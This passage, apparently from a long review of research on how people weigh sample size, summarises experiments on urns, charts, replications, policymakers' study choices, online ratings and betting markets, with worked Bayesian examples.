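Imprecise perception, like a reluctance to sound certain, can explain why someone gives nearly the same probability for two samples that differ in strength of evidence. But it can't explain why most of Evans and Dusoir's students chose the sample with the higher proportion, because even when perception is imprecise, stronger evidence leads to a higher answer on average.

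The explanation in the first row of the table fits all three results, and the model of people who doubt the law of large numbers also gives a plausible size for the second. With ψ at 10, the model implies that people's log odds will be 15% to 20% lower after three cards than after one equally strong card, whether the evidence is weak or strong. But it also implies that people will judge the single card correctly, and they don't. Explaining both results takes at least two errors, one in judging how strong evidence is and another in judging how much the number of observations adds.

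In Antoniou and colleagues' dice experiment, people responded too weakly to sample size even when they placed bets and never stated a probability, so their errors didn't come merely from a dislike of stating high probabilities. Thaler let participants buy up to three cards before guessing which deck was in use. Most bought at least one card from a 55–45 deck, when buying none would have paid best. When the majority suit made up 73% of the deck, buying three was best, but 81% bought fewer. Curiosity could explain the extra purchases, and a preference for middling options could explain some of the missing ones, but with the 73% deck more people bought zero or one card than two or three. A reluctance to express certainty can't account for this, although a reluctance to feel certain might.

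The test with one accurate card has so far replaced only three cards. Replacing twelve or sixty would be more informative, because explanations that involve sample size predict a much larger difference there. Such an experiment might find a gap like the one in the card-deck results, where the fitted rule gives 87% for one card as strong as 8 *a*'s and 4 *b*'s, but people who saw those twelve cards said 70%. If the same participants gave similar answers to both, imprecise perception of strength would explain most of the shortfall. If a gap remained, and widened with sixty cards, it would have to come from the way people treat many observations.

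## How readers of studies and charts use sample size, and what helps them

People in urn experiments know what each urn contains and have to state a probability. Readers of a survey or a medical trial usually see only a result and the number of participants, and have to decide how much to trust the result.

### Confidence in a single study

*Relative Insensitivity to Sample Sizes in Judgments of Frequency Distributions* (Zhan and Savani, 2022) reports six experiments on how confident people are in a sample's result. Each participant saw one sample size, which was 50, 100 or 400 times larger for some participants than for others. Confidence rose only slightly with sample size, and people trusted results from 30 observations about as much as results from 3,000.

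The 3,914 participants included university statistics students and senior executives. Zhan says in UNSW BusinessThink's *Sample size matters* that neither group did better than the general public. Even with a sample of three, participants' average confidence was 6.6 out of 10, which Zhan considers far too high.

Whether 6.6 is too high depends on the result and on how people read the scale. If a reader with no prior opinion learns that two of the three customers surveyed preferred a new design, the probability that most customers prefer it is 69%, so 6.6 out of 10 would be about right. If 18 out of 30 preferred it, the probability would be about 86%, and 1,800 out of 3,000 would make it practically certain. For results like these, the clearer mistake is that readers' confidence hardly rises with sample size. For a very lopsided result, such as 27 out of 30, confidence should already be so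 high that a larger sample could raise it only slightly.

The points on a rating scale also have no fixed meaning. People who see only one study may compare it with others of similar size. A person shown a sample of 30 and a person shown a sample of 3,000 might then both rate their trust at 7 out of 10, even though each would trust the larger study more if they saw the two together.

### One sample size or several

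Zhan and Savani showed each person only one sample size because they think earlier experiments overstated how well people use sample size. In many of those experiments, each participant judged several samples of different sizes. If little else changes between questions, participants can guess that sample size is supposed to matter. This could help explain why Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found so few cases of sample-size neglect among studies that measured confidence.

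Some of the urn results fit this argument. Kahneman and Tversky gave each group of participants one sample from the card decks, and the groups' answers implied a size coefficient of only 0.05. Griffin and Tversky's students each judged samples ranging from 3 to 33 spins, and their coefficient was 0.17 or 0.31, depending on the calculation. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of seeing several sizes.

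Showing people several sample sizes probably makes them respond more to sample size, but not enough, and they can still largely neglect it. The hospital question gives both hospitals' sizes, yet most students got it wrong. The students in the wheel experiment saw a small and a large sample side by side, but used sample size only when the proportions were equal. In the poker-chip experiment, every student judged three sample sizes, and their answers still fell further short of the correct ones for larger samples.

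Zhan and Savani's design is closer to the situation of someone reading the news, who usually sees one study at a time. A doctor comparing two trials of the same drug is more like a participant who sees several sample sizes.

### Charts of small and large surveys

The chart experiment by Kim and colleagues also showed each person only one data set, but it avoided the problem with rating scales by asking for a range of plausible percentages, which means the same thing whatever other studies a person has in mind. Even so, the typical person treated samples of 158 and 750,000 people as almost equally informative.

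The charts may have made part of the difference in sample size hard to see. They used rows of icons, and each icon in the larger chart stood for 600 people. That chart therefore had about 1,250 icons, roughly eight times as many as a chart with one icon for each of 158 people, although its sample was almost 5,000 times as large. But even a reader who looked only at the icons should have noticed an eightfold difference, and the median perceived sample size differed by only a quarter.

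Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, with 4,800 participants and a more ordinary large sample. Participants saw either the share of residents in assisted living centres who have dementia (42%) or the share of American adults who want third-trimester abortion to be illegal in all circumstances (37%). Each figure came from a sample of either 158 or 5,208 people.

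In most versions of the experiment, the most common result was a best estimate within two percentage points of the Bayesian one. This is easy with a large sample, because nearly all the weight belongs on the data and readers only have to repeat the percentage in the chart. Their uncertainty is better evidence of how they use sample size. Most people were too uncertain, but about 30% of the people who saw a small sample were too certain, compared with less than 17% of those who saw a large one.

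It is less clear how much too uncertain they were. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues report that the variance of most people's beliefs was 10% to 50% too high for all the data sets. That would be a small error, making the stated ranges only 5% to 22% too wide. It would also mean that people who saw the larger sample gave ranges that were narrower by nearly the right amount. But the researchers also call the errors in uncertainty substantial for large samples, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

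The article also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a person's whole distribution is from the correct one. It averaged 11 for small samples and 50 for large ones. But when the correct distribution is narrow, even a small error in the best estimate raises the divergence sharply. With 5,208 observations, the correct standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so an estimate two points off is almost three standard deviations away. The study therefore gives good evidence that people are too uncertain more often with large samples, but weaker evidence of how large the error is.

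Some participants may have doubted the data. In a preliminary survey, people picked the abortion figure as the most likely to have been manipulated and the dementia figure as the least likely. In the main experiment, more people stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs when they saw the abortion figure. But distrust can't easily explain everything, because people were also too uncertain about the dementia figure, which came from a national health agency.

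In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023), participants saw scatterplots of small samples (9 points) or large ones (40 points) and described the true relationship between two variables, such as phone screen time and hours of sleep. The large samples always looked like the true relationship, but even participants who had first stated what they expected reached the right conclusion from them only 66% of the time.

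A tendency to see patterns in random points fits the results of Koonchanok and colleagues at least as well as their own suggestion that people may have underestimated how much a large sample tells them. In the second of their two experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 12 times as high when there was a real relationship as when there was none. Many errors were therefore false positives, which have little to do with undervaluing large samples.

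Participants noticed sample size when asked whether the data were reliable. In the second experiment, their odds of trusting a large sample were 2.4 times as high as their odds of trusting a small one, when both resembled the true pattern. But their conclusions were no more accurate with the large sample. People who only described the pattern they saw would do equally well with both samples, so this result is little evidence that sample size affected participants' conclusions.

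### Researchers as readers

Researchers also have trouble with sample size, as the 1971 survey of psychologists showed. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) suspect that this is one reason psychologists keep running studies that are too small. In 1962, Jacob Cohen examined 70 studies and found that on average they had an 18% chance of detecting a small effect and a 48% chance of detecting a medium one. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found no improvement 27 years later. But small studies are cheaper and quicker, so researchers may run them even if they understand the risk.

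Replications show how researchers respond to large samples. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, asked 1,096 psychologists about published findings that several laboratories were going to test again in 27 replications, 25 of them from one large project. The psychologists read summaries of the original results, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Twelve to 18 months later, they read the replication results and answered again.

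McDiarmid compared psychologists' answers after a replication with what Bayes' rule implied, given their earlier answers. The psychologists changed their minds substantially and in the right direction, but not by enough, whether the replication should have made them more confident or less.

In principle, a large replication can outweigh the original study almost completely. If someone's belief rests on a study of 100 people and a replication with the same methods has 5,000, the replication should get 98% of the weight. But psychologists may reasonably change their minds less if they know of other evidence for the original finding, or think that the replication differed from the original study in some important way.

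Self-interest doesn't seem to be the main cause of the underreaction. The psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as they had predicted they would, and they showed no sign of becoming more critical of replications that contradicted them. Those with a personal stake in a finding were not detectably more stubborn. The psychologists may have discounted all replications for the same reason, such as doubts about their quality, or they may have misjudged how much a large sample can tell them. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies only the size of the replication.

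The right response to a published result also depends on how researchers and journals select what they publish. In *When Samples Shape Significance*, Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026) re-estimated results from 24 papers in leading economics journals, using 40 new samples from the same source for each result. The t-statistics, which measure how many standard errors a result is from zero, shrank by 31% on average. The study doesn't test how readers use sample size, but it suggests they should start with some doubt about a published effect.

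The question from the 1971 survey gives an idea of how much this could matter. If the first result was inflated and should shrink by 31%, the chance of a second significant result falls from 48% to about 29%, even further from the researchers' median answer of 85%. (The 31% comes from economics, and the figure for a small psychology experiment could be quite different.)

### Showing readers the uncertainty

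A chart could show readers how much results might vary between samples of a given size if they can't judge this themselves. Kim and colleagues tested an animated chart that showed a new percentage every 0.4 seconds, each a result that another sample of the same size might have given. The percentage typically moved about three points from its average for samples of 158 people, but hardly moved for samples of 750,000.

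| Perceived sample size | 158 people | 750,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Still chart, median | 97 | 216 |
| Animated chart, median | 166 | 734 |
| Still chart, mean | 326 | 810 |
| Animated chart, mean | 327 | 60,269 |

The animation brought the median for the small sample close to the correct number. For the large sample, it more than tripled the median to 734, which is still only about a thousandth of the correct number, 750,000. The mean rose much more, which suggests that a few people understood the display very well. In the statistical analysis, the animation reduced error by only about a tenth as much as the larger data set increased it.

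People can use this animation without knowing anything about sample size, because they only have to see how much the percentage moves. It may therefore help them judge one chart without preparing them to judge a study that reports only the number of participants.

Kim, Kayongo and colleagues showed people a static chart with a shaded range around the percentage. On average, the chart brought people no closer to the Bayesian answer than the percentage and sample size alone did. They then added one of two aids based on the beliefs the reader had stated before seeing the data. One showed how many times more information the data contained than those beliefs, and the other showed the updated belief given by Bayes' rule.

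With the small dementia sample, readers given the recommended belief came closer to the Bayesian answer than readers given the shaded chart in 59% of random pairings. The figure for the other aid, the comparison of information, was 57%. An aid with no effect would score 50%. With the large dementia sample, only the recommended belief helped, and its figure fell to 56%. Neither aid helped reliably with the large abortion sample.

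The recommended belief seems to have worked mainly by improving people's best estimates. Neither aid clearly reduced the errors in how uncertain people were, even though one showed them the correct amount of uncertainty. Readers may have copied the middle of the recommended distribution and paid less attention to its width.

Zhan and Savani told participants in words how strong the evidence was, based on a statistical test that compared how well the data fitted an effect and no effect. This made participants more sensitive to sample size. Zhan recommends explaining such results in plain language in news reports and product information. An American environmental group already does something similar for skincare products, with one score for a product's hazard and another for the amount of data available.

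This approach is promising because the writer works out what the sample size implies, and the reader only has to understand the conclusion. But the reader then depends on the writer to do the calculation properly. As with the animation, an improvement in people's confidence wouldn't show that they could now use sample size by themselves.

### Stating a belief before seeing the data

Another possible remedy is to ask readers what they expect before they see a chart. The first two chart studies had mixed results. In the 2019 study, Kim and colleagues found only a small and unreliable improvement. In the 2020 study, people who stated their beliefs first came closer to the Bayesian answer than people who didn't, with all four data sets. However, the researchers had to assume what the second group believed beforehand, which makes the comparison less direct.

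Koonchanok and colleagues found a larger effect in their first experiment, with 80 participants. Stating an expectation raised the share of correct conclusions from 44.5% to 54%. It also lowered the share of reported relationships that were false from 53.5% to 47.2%.

This result may look better than it is because of how the researchers chose the true relationships. They asked 40 people what they believed about each pair of variables, then kept the questions with a clear average answer and treated that answer as the truth. Anything that made participants rely more on common beliefs would therefore tend to make them more accurate. On a topic that most people are wrong about, the same remedy might make them less accurate.

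The improvement was similar for small and large samples, so there is no sign that people learned to treat the two differently. The people who had stated an expectation were also more suspicious of large samples, and their odds of calling one reliable were only about a third of the other participants' odds. This estimate is rough because each person saw two large samples in that experiment. One participant rejected a large sample because it didn't match what they believed.

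In their second experiment, Koonchanok and colleagues asked all 120 participants for their expectations first. Some then saw a shaded range showing where future observations were likely to fall, and others saw the points that contradicted their expectation marked in red. Neither addition reliably improved accuracy or trust in large samples.

### Training with simulated experiments

Bishop and colleagues tested whether experience can teach people to use sample size. They recruited 100 people who had studied life or social sciences and gave them a computer game with 80 simulated experiments. A treatment raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations in half of the experiments and did nothing in the other half. Players first saw 10 people in each group. They could answer at once or watch the groups double in size every two seconds, up to 320 people each.

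A correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 4. The table shows the best a player could do by always answering at the same sample size and choosing the likelier explanation.

| People in each group | Chance of being right | Average points per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 40 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 83% | 2.6 |
| 160 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 320 | 97% | 3.8 |

Players also got a 2-point bonus for a correct answer at the first sample size where one explanation was 40 times as likely as the other. A player who waited could lose only this bonus and a few seconds.

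Players earned more in the last 20 experiments than in the first 20. The 38% who said they had learned to wait for larger samples earned more by the end than the rest, who relied more on the difference between the two averages. That difference is often misleading in small samples.

Participants took a quiz of six four-choice questions about sample size before and after the game. Guessing would give an average score of 1.5. Participants averaged about 1.8 before the game and 1.7 afterwards. People who had improved most in the game did no better on the second quiz than people who hadn't improved. Even those who said they had learned to wait scored slightly lower than before.

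Some of the quiz answers show how hard it is to tell caution from an understanding of sample size. In one question, a sample with an average of 158 came from a population that averaged either 158 or 160, with a standard deviation of 6 either way. A sample of 10 favours the first population by only 1.7 to 1, but a sample of 160 favours it by more than 7,000 to 1. The most common answer for both sizes was that the two populations were equally likely. In a similar question about whether animals had been poisoned, the most common answer for both sizes was to collect more data, which was sensible with 10 animals but unnecessary with 160.

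Players could therefore do well in the game by learning to answer later, without learning how the value of a sample depends on its size. In a pilot version, 20 people had to choose a sample size and lost one point for each step up, a penalty for waiting that the final version didn't have. Their results didn't improve. The group was small and the pilot differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that players of the final version mainly learned to wait.

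Explicit teaching may work better. Bishop and colleagues cite a web tutorial by Aberson and others that had students draw samples of different sizes, taught them about the standard error, and improved their understanding of how averages behave. But in a study by Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, people given long interactive training came to understand the effects of sample size better and still couldn't answer questions about how much averages vary in samples of different sizes.

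In another study that Bishop and colleagues describe, Yoon and others reduced people's trust in small samples by teaching them directly, letting them play a training game, or letting them watch someone else play it. In one test question, a girl scored twice in her first football match, and her father predicted that she would be her team's top scorer all season. People were asked how confident they were in his prediction. They can do better on a question like this by becoming more sceptical of everything. To show they had learned to use sample size, they would also have to become more confident about large samples.

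### Bolder answers or better use of sample size

Feedback in an urn experiment can have the opposite effect, making people's answers more extreme for every sample. Suppose someone says 70% after seeing 4 *a*'s and 2 *b*'s from the card decks, and their log odds grow with sample size at the pooled rate of 0.41. After hearing the correct answers several times, they double all their log odds.

| Cards seen | Correct | Before feedback | After doubling log odds |
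|---|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*'s, 2 *b*'s | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| 8 *a*'s, 4 *b*'s | 94% | 75% | 90% |
| 40 *a*'s, 20 *b*'s | 99.9999% | 90% | 98.7% |

All three answers are now closer to the correct ones, but the size coefficient is still 0.41. In terms of odds, the person is slightly too sure after six cards and still far too unsure after sixty. An experimenter who looked only at the average error would probably think the feedback had worked.

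The students in Wheeler and Beach's experiment seem to have learned more than this, since feedback changed both their bets and their expectations about samples. But every sample had eight draws, so they could have learned what samples of eight look like without learning anything about samples of eighty.

The experiment by Çelen and colleagues varied the number of draws, but only between one extra ball and three. Feedback brought most of the students' prices down towards the correct values. A better test of whether they had learned to value sample size is how much more they would pay for three balls than for one.

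| Extra amount for three balls, in tokens | 60–40 urns | 75–25 urns | 90–10 urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14 | 28 | 22 |
| Without feedback | 45 | 46 | 32 |
| With feedback | 29 | 29 | 7 |

With feedback, the extra amount students offered for two more balls was almost exactly right for the 75–25 urns but still twice what it should have been for the 60–40 urns. For the 90–10 urns, it went from 10 tokens too high to 15 too low. The students learned to offer less for evidence in general, but they did not consistently learn what two more balls were worth.

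## Sample size in the decisions of policymakers, shoppers and investors

Most people in the experiments so far judged coins, urns or surveys on subjects they had no responsibility for. Officials, shoppers and investors know more about their own decisions and have more to lose from a bad one. But most research on them uses survey tasks, and studies of real decisions rarely measure sample size directly.

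### What officials pay for a larger study

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) surveyed 764 Brazilian municipal officials, almost half of them mayors. The officials first guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They then received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and stated how many they would give up to learn the result of an evaluation of such a programme. They knew only the evaluation's location and sample size: 123 in Michigan, 130 in Jamaica, 1,420 in Colombia or 4,667 across the United States.

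The officials offered 45 tickets on average, and about 9% more for the two large studies than for the two small ones. This premium for large studies was 2.4 tickets when only one study was on sale, which could be chance, and 4.4 tickets when officials priced three studies together. The two premiums aren't reliably different, but the direction of the difference fits Zhan and Savani's view that people pay more attention to sample size when they see several sizes.

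Officials who learned a study's result could then revise their guess, which allows a sharper test. As in the example of the town's commuting survey, a Bayesian's weight on the data divided by the weight on the prior is n/n0, where n0 is the number of observations the prior is worth. An official's n0 is unknown, but each official saw a randomly chosen study, so n0 should be about the same on average for every study. It therefore cancels when one study's ratio is divided by another's.

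| Studies compared | Ratio of sample sizes | Ratio of the weights officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia and Jamaica | 10.9 | 1.8 |
| United States and Michigan | 37.9 | 5.4 |

If officials followed Bayes' rule and chance were the only source of error, the two columns would match. Instead, the weights grew with roughly the 0.25 power of sample size in the first comparison and the 0.46 power in the second. The pooled urn experiments gave a similar exponent, 0.41, for log odds.

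But error comes from differences between places as well as from chance, because a programme that works in Jamaica may work less well in Brazil. Suppose the true effect typically differs between places by a tenth of a standard deviation in test scores, and each study compared two groups of equal size. The Colombian study should then get only about 3 times the weight of the Jamaican one, and the American study about 4 times the weight of the one from Michigan. The officials' 1.8 would still be too low, but their 5.4 would be more than enough. Hjort and colleagues rightly call their calculation suggestive.

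The large studies had also found smaller effects, and officials may have given them more weight because small effects seemed more believable. An unplanned difference between the conferences gives some evidence against this explanation. At 6 of the 14 conferences, the researchers reported longer-term results for the small studies, and these effects were smaller too. The extra weight officials gave the large studies didn't clearly change.

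Officials offered only 9% more for the large studies before they knew the results, but gave them 53% more weight when they revised their guesses afterward. They seem to have undervalued information that they would later use.

### Whether officials respond to sample size at all

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found a clear preference for larger studies in a survey of 2,079 American state and local education officials. Each official compared five pairs of imaginary studies of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and chose the more useful study in each pair. Raising the sample from 500 students to 2,000 made a study 10.9 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Raising it further to 15,000 had a smaller effect per added student, which is sensible because the standard error also falls by less per added student. With two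 groups of equal size, it is about 0.09 standard deviations for 500 students, 0.045 for 2,000 and 0.016 for 15,000.

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, found that sample size had almost no effect on which programmes American local government employees recommended. In a November 2025 survey, they showed 1,713 employees pairs of imaginary programmes, each with up to 15 facts about the programme and its evaluation, and asked them to recommend one or neither. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 made a recommendation only 3.2 percentage points more likely, while showing a large effect instead of no effect made it 28 points more likely.

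The 3.2 points are a poor measure of underreaction because a larger sample shouldn't always help a programme. Some of the imaginary programmes had no effect or made matters worse, and a larger sample is a stronger reason to reject those. A Bayesian's responses to good and bad results could therefore cancel out, leaving an average close to zero.

A better test is whether a large effect counts for more when the sample is large. Spohn and colleagues report that the weight officials put on effect size did not depend on any other feature of the evidence, so a large effect seems to have counted about as much with 20 participants as with 5,000. Officials also rated evaluations with large effects as more trustworthy, even when nothing else differed.

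The two surveys may disagree because Nakajima's officials never saw the studies' results, so they had to judge a study by its size, location and method. Spohn and colleagues' officials could see the effect and mostly relied on it. This would match Griffin and Tversky's idea that people respond first to the strength of evidence. It also fits the Brazilian officials, who knew the sample size but not the result when they named their prices.

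Officials may also have overlooked sample size because it was one of 15 facts, whereas Nakajima had listed only six. But in pilot studies, Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 facts and those with more than 20. Many of their tables also showed whether the result was statistically significant, which makes the sample size partly redundant. Officials hardly used that information either. A significant result raised their recommendations by only 4.2 points compared with an insignificant one.

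The participants may also be unrepresentative, since only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part. But people who volunteer for a survey about research probably care more about research than their colleagues do, so the true response to sample size could be even weaker.

### Precision in other forms

Evaluations often report a confidence interval, a range around the estimate that narrows as the sample grows. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether professionals use these intervals. They interviewed about 400 policymakers, aid workers and researchers, mostly at World Bank workshops and offices.

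This too was mainly a survey task. Respondents stated how likely an imaginary programme was to have various effects on school enrolment, saw two imaginary results, and answered again. The weight they gave to the results depended less on the width of the intervals around them than Bayes' rule requires, although the difference was statistically clear in only one of three analyses. The data did not show that the researchers among the respondents did better than the policymakers.

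The typical respondent treated the intervals as narrower than they were. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after reading six typical studies, such a person would be 95% sure of a range 2.2 percentage points wide, whereas a Bayesian's range would be 3.2 points wide. People who underreact to precision can therefore become overconfident if most of the studies they read are imprecise.

In another part of the interview, respondents divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one person's choice. Widening the intervals from 2 points on either side to 5, as would happen with a sample less than a sixth the size, cut the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points. Raising the estimated effects by one point increased that share by 7.1 percentage points. So these 308 people did care about precision. It is impossible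 to calculate whether they cared enough, because the right division also depends on what else they valued.

Vivalt and Coville then ran an online experiment with members of the public. It comes close to a direct test of prices, which the urn experiments lacked. Participants could win a bonus for accurately guessing a programme's effect, and they offered up to 100 tokens for the result of a further study. The researchers described each study's precision either as a confidence interval or as the equivalent sample size.

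| Width of the 95% interval (points) | Bayesian's price | Price when told the interval | Price when told the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 39.8 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| 9.8 | 12.4 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| 14.3 | 4.9 | 17.4 | 14.6 |

The sample behind the top row is about seven times as large as the one behind the bottom row. A Bayesian would pay eight times as much for the larger sample, but people offered only 1.8 times as much when they knew the sample sizes and 1.3 times as much when they knew the intervals. They offered too little for precise studies and about three times too much for the least precise one.

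Confusion about the pricing task could make all the offers too similar, but it wouldn't explain why people responded more to sample sizes than to intervals. Many participants misunderstood the intervals, since they offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that gave the same information. About nine in ten recruits failed the attention checks, so the results come from an unusually careful minority.

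Officials may respond weakly to many kinds of number, not just sample size. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 American federal employees for the highest price at which they would fund various imaginary programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and what they changed, but the survey did not vary how many people an evaluation had studied. The employees valued a programme with ten times the total impact only about 2.1 times as much.

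Some of that may reflect what the employees wanted, for example if they saw value in launching any new programme. But when Toma and Bell showed two versions of a programme side by side, the employees' response to impact became 79% stronger. A calculator that worked out the yearly cost per person strengthened it by 60%. Preferences alone wouldn't change so much with the presentation, so the employees must also have found the numbers hard to use. Sample size, which affects a programme's value less directly, is probably hard to use too.

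### When more reviews make a product a worse bet

Online shops show an average rating next to the number of ratings, so shoppers see the strength of the evidence (the average) and its weight (the number) together. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the Stars*, compared Amazon's ratings for 1,272 products with test scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports* and found an average correlation of only 0.18. One reason is that many of the averages were based on few ratings. In separate survey tasks, people judging product quality relied heavily on the average and much less on the number of ratings.

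In published replies, the marketing researchers Winer and Fader thought a low correlation was to be expected, because buyers and testing laboratories judge different things. Simonson, another marketing researcher, objected that shoppers learn other things from reviews besides the average score. Both replies weaken the claim that ratings mislead shoppers about quality, but they don't explain why people would neglect the number of ratings. Someone who only wants to know what other buyers think should still trust an average of 500 ratings more than an average of five.

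Trusting an average more can lower a shopper's estimate of the product. Suppose products on a site typically average 4.2 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between products and 1.2 between individual ratings of the same product. A shopper's prior then carries as much weight as 1.2²/0.4², or 9, ratings. The table compares two products with the same average, one with 10 reviews and one with 200.

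| Average of both products | Best estimate with 10 reviews | Best estimate with 200 reviews | Chance that the less-reviewed product is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 stars | 4.5 | 4.8 | 18% |
| 4.2 stars | 4.2 | 4.2 | 50% |
| 3.0 stars | 3.6 | 3.1 | 96% |

An average of 3 stars from 10 reviews may just be bad luck, and the product's true quality is probably closer to the typical rating of 4.2. The same average from 200 reviews leaves little doubt that the product is poor. Among badly rated products, the shopper should therefore prefer the one with fewer reviews.

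Powell, Yu and colleagues (2017) found in *The Love of Large Numbers* that people often overreact to sample size. Online participants chose between pairs of phone cases with different average ratings and numbers of reviews. They tended to prefer the case with more reviews, even when both ratings were low and the other case was probably better according to a statistical model based on millions of Amazon reviews.

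These shoppers did use the number of reviews, but as a point in the product's favour rather than as a measure of how far to trust the rating, perhaps because many reviews suggest that many people bought it. This would make sense if popular products were usually better, but Powell and colleagues found no relationship between the number of reviews and the average rating on Amazon. Cautious shoppers might also prefer a product whose quality is well known, but in the example they would give up half a star on average to get a product that is almost certainly poor.

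*The Love of Large Numbers Revisited* (Heck, Seiling and Bröder, 2020) found the same preference among 244 new participants. People also chose faster and more confidently when the better-rated product had more reviews. Heck and colleagues suggest that people look for a choice that all the information seems to support, so they don't count a large number of reviews against a product.

The students in the wheel experiment did better, as most chose the wheel with fewer spins when both had a poor record. But they had a target to reach, whereas shoppers don't, and nothing in the display suggests that a product could be a bad choice because it is well documented.

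### Bets and investments that repeat

In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler surveyed people on how they judge the risk of a long series of favorable bets. They offered 150 plays of a bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 cents and a 10% chance of losing 50 cents. The series wins $6 on average. It loses money only if more than 25 of the bets lose, and the expected number of losing bets is 15.

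49% of participants accepted the series. On average, they estimated the chance of losing money overall at 24%, but it is about 0.3%. When Benartzi and Thaler showed people the correct distribution of total winnings, 90% accepted.

With ψ at 10, the model of people who doubt the law of large numbers gives a 19% chance of an overall loss, close to the average answer of 24%. But the average may differ from the typical answer, since a few people who answered 50% would raise it a lot.

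A dislike of losses could also make people reject the series, especially if they think about the bets one at a time, which is the short-sightedness Benartzi and Thaler had in mind. This dislike explains some refusals but not the answers about the chance of an overall loss, because those concerned the whole series. The two errors may well occur together, since a person who thinks about each bet separately has little reason to work out how 150 of them add up.

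In the same survey research, university employees said how they would invest their retirement savings. They actually faced this choice, although their answers did not affect their savings. Those who saw a chart of possible one-year returns said they would put about 40% in shares. Those who saw 30-year returns calculated from the same data chose about 90%.

Trading could in principle correct such errors, because investors who judge evidence well can profit from those who don't. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) tested this with laboratory markets in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*. Traders still relied too much on the strength of information and too little on its weight. Laboratory markets are small, though, and have no professional traders looking for mispriced shares.

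### Tests in betting and options markets

Augenblick and colleagues' theory of imprecise perception predicts that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The researchers tested this in real markets, using more than 5 million transactions in bets on about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prices imply a probability for each outcome, but nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, so the researchers couldn't compare the market with Bayes' rule directly.

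Instead, they used the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs should move only as much as uncertainty falls. The uncertainty of a belief with probability p is p × (1−p), and the movement is the square of each change in p. On average the two must be equal:

average squared change in belief = average fall in uncertainty

Suppose a bettor starts at 50%, gets a signal that is right 60% of the time, and then learns the result. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, so the squared changes in a Bayesian's belief add up to 0.25 on average. The Bayesian moves to 60% or 40% after the signal. A bettor who overreacts and moves to 65% or 35% has an average total of 0.265, and one who underreacts and moves to 55% or 45% has an average total of 0.245.

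Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome to separate weak signals from strong ones. Today's news is a weak signal of share prices in three months but a strong signal of share prices tomorrow. In both kinds of market, beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the options market, this pattern disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. When the researchers regressed movement in beliefs on the fall in uncertainty, the constant was above zero and the slope was below one. In a Bayesian market, the constant would be zero and the slope would be one.

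These results show that experience and high stakes don't remove the pattern found in the laboratory. Market prices can also reflect attitudes to risk, and they depend on the traders who set them rather than on the average investor. But the financial risks that affect share options can't easily explain the pattern in sports betting.

This research uses signal strength as a proxy for sample size, and the time left as a proxy for signal strength. A goal in the last minute is strong evidence about who will win, but it is only one observation. The market data therefore support the idea that people underreact to strong evidence of any kind, but they can't show whether people underreact more when the strength comes from many observations, as participants did in the card experiments.

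Company news has the same limitation, because an earnings report sums up a great many sales but no one can say how many independent observations it represents. Augenblick and colleagues point out that a share's price tends to keep drifting in the same direction after an earnings announcement, as if investors had underreacted at first, while the stock market as a whole seems to move too much. Both findings fit the theory, since earnings are fairly strong evidence and most daily news is weak.

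### Why field data rarely isolate sample size

Large samples usually differ from small ones in other ways that matter to the person deciding. Vivalt and Coville note that small pilot programmes run by charities often have larger but less certain effects, and that programmes often do worse when they expand. An official who trusts a large evaluation more may be responding to the size of the programme. When Hjort and colleagues questioned 294 of their officials afterwards, 59% of those who preferred large studies gave statistical precision as a reason. Others said that large studies were more likely to cover programmes run at scale (23%) or by a government (15%).

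Online reviews have a similar problem because the number of reviews also depends on how long a product has been on sale and how many people have bought it. A shop's sales records could show that products with more reviews sell better, but not whether buyers trusted the ratings more or just chose what was popular.

Random assignment would solve this, and Hjort and colleagues have shown that it is possible with real policy. In a field experiment with 1,818 Brazilian municipalities, they invited a random half of the mayors to a session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from 32%. But every session presented the same studies, so the experiment can't show whether larger studies would have persuaded more mayors.

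Comparing sessions that describe large studies with sessions that describe small ones would take a much bigger experiment. If the difference in adoption were 3.2 percentage points, the same as the effect of sample size in Spohn and colleagues' survey, researchers would need about 7,500 municipalities, more than Brazil's 5,570, for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if every mayor attended.

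## When discounting a large sample is justified

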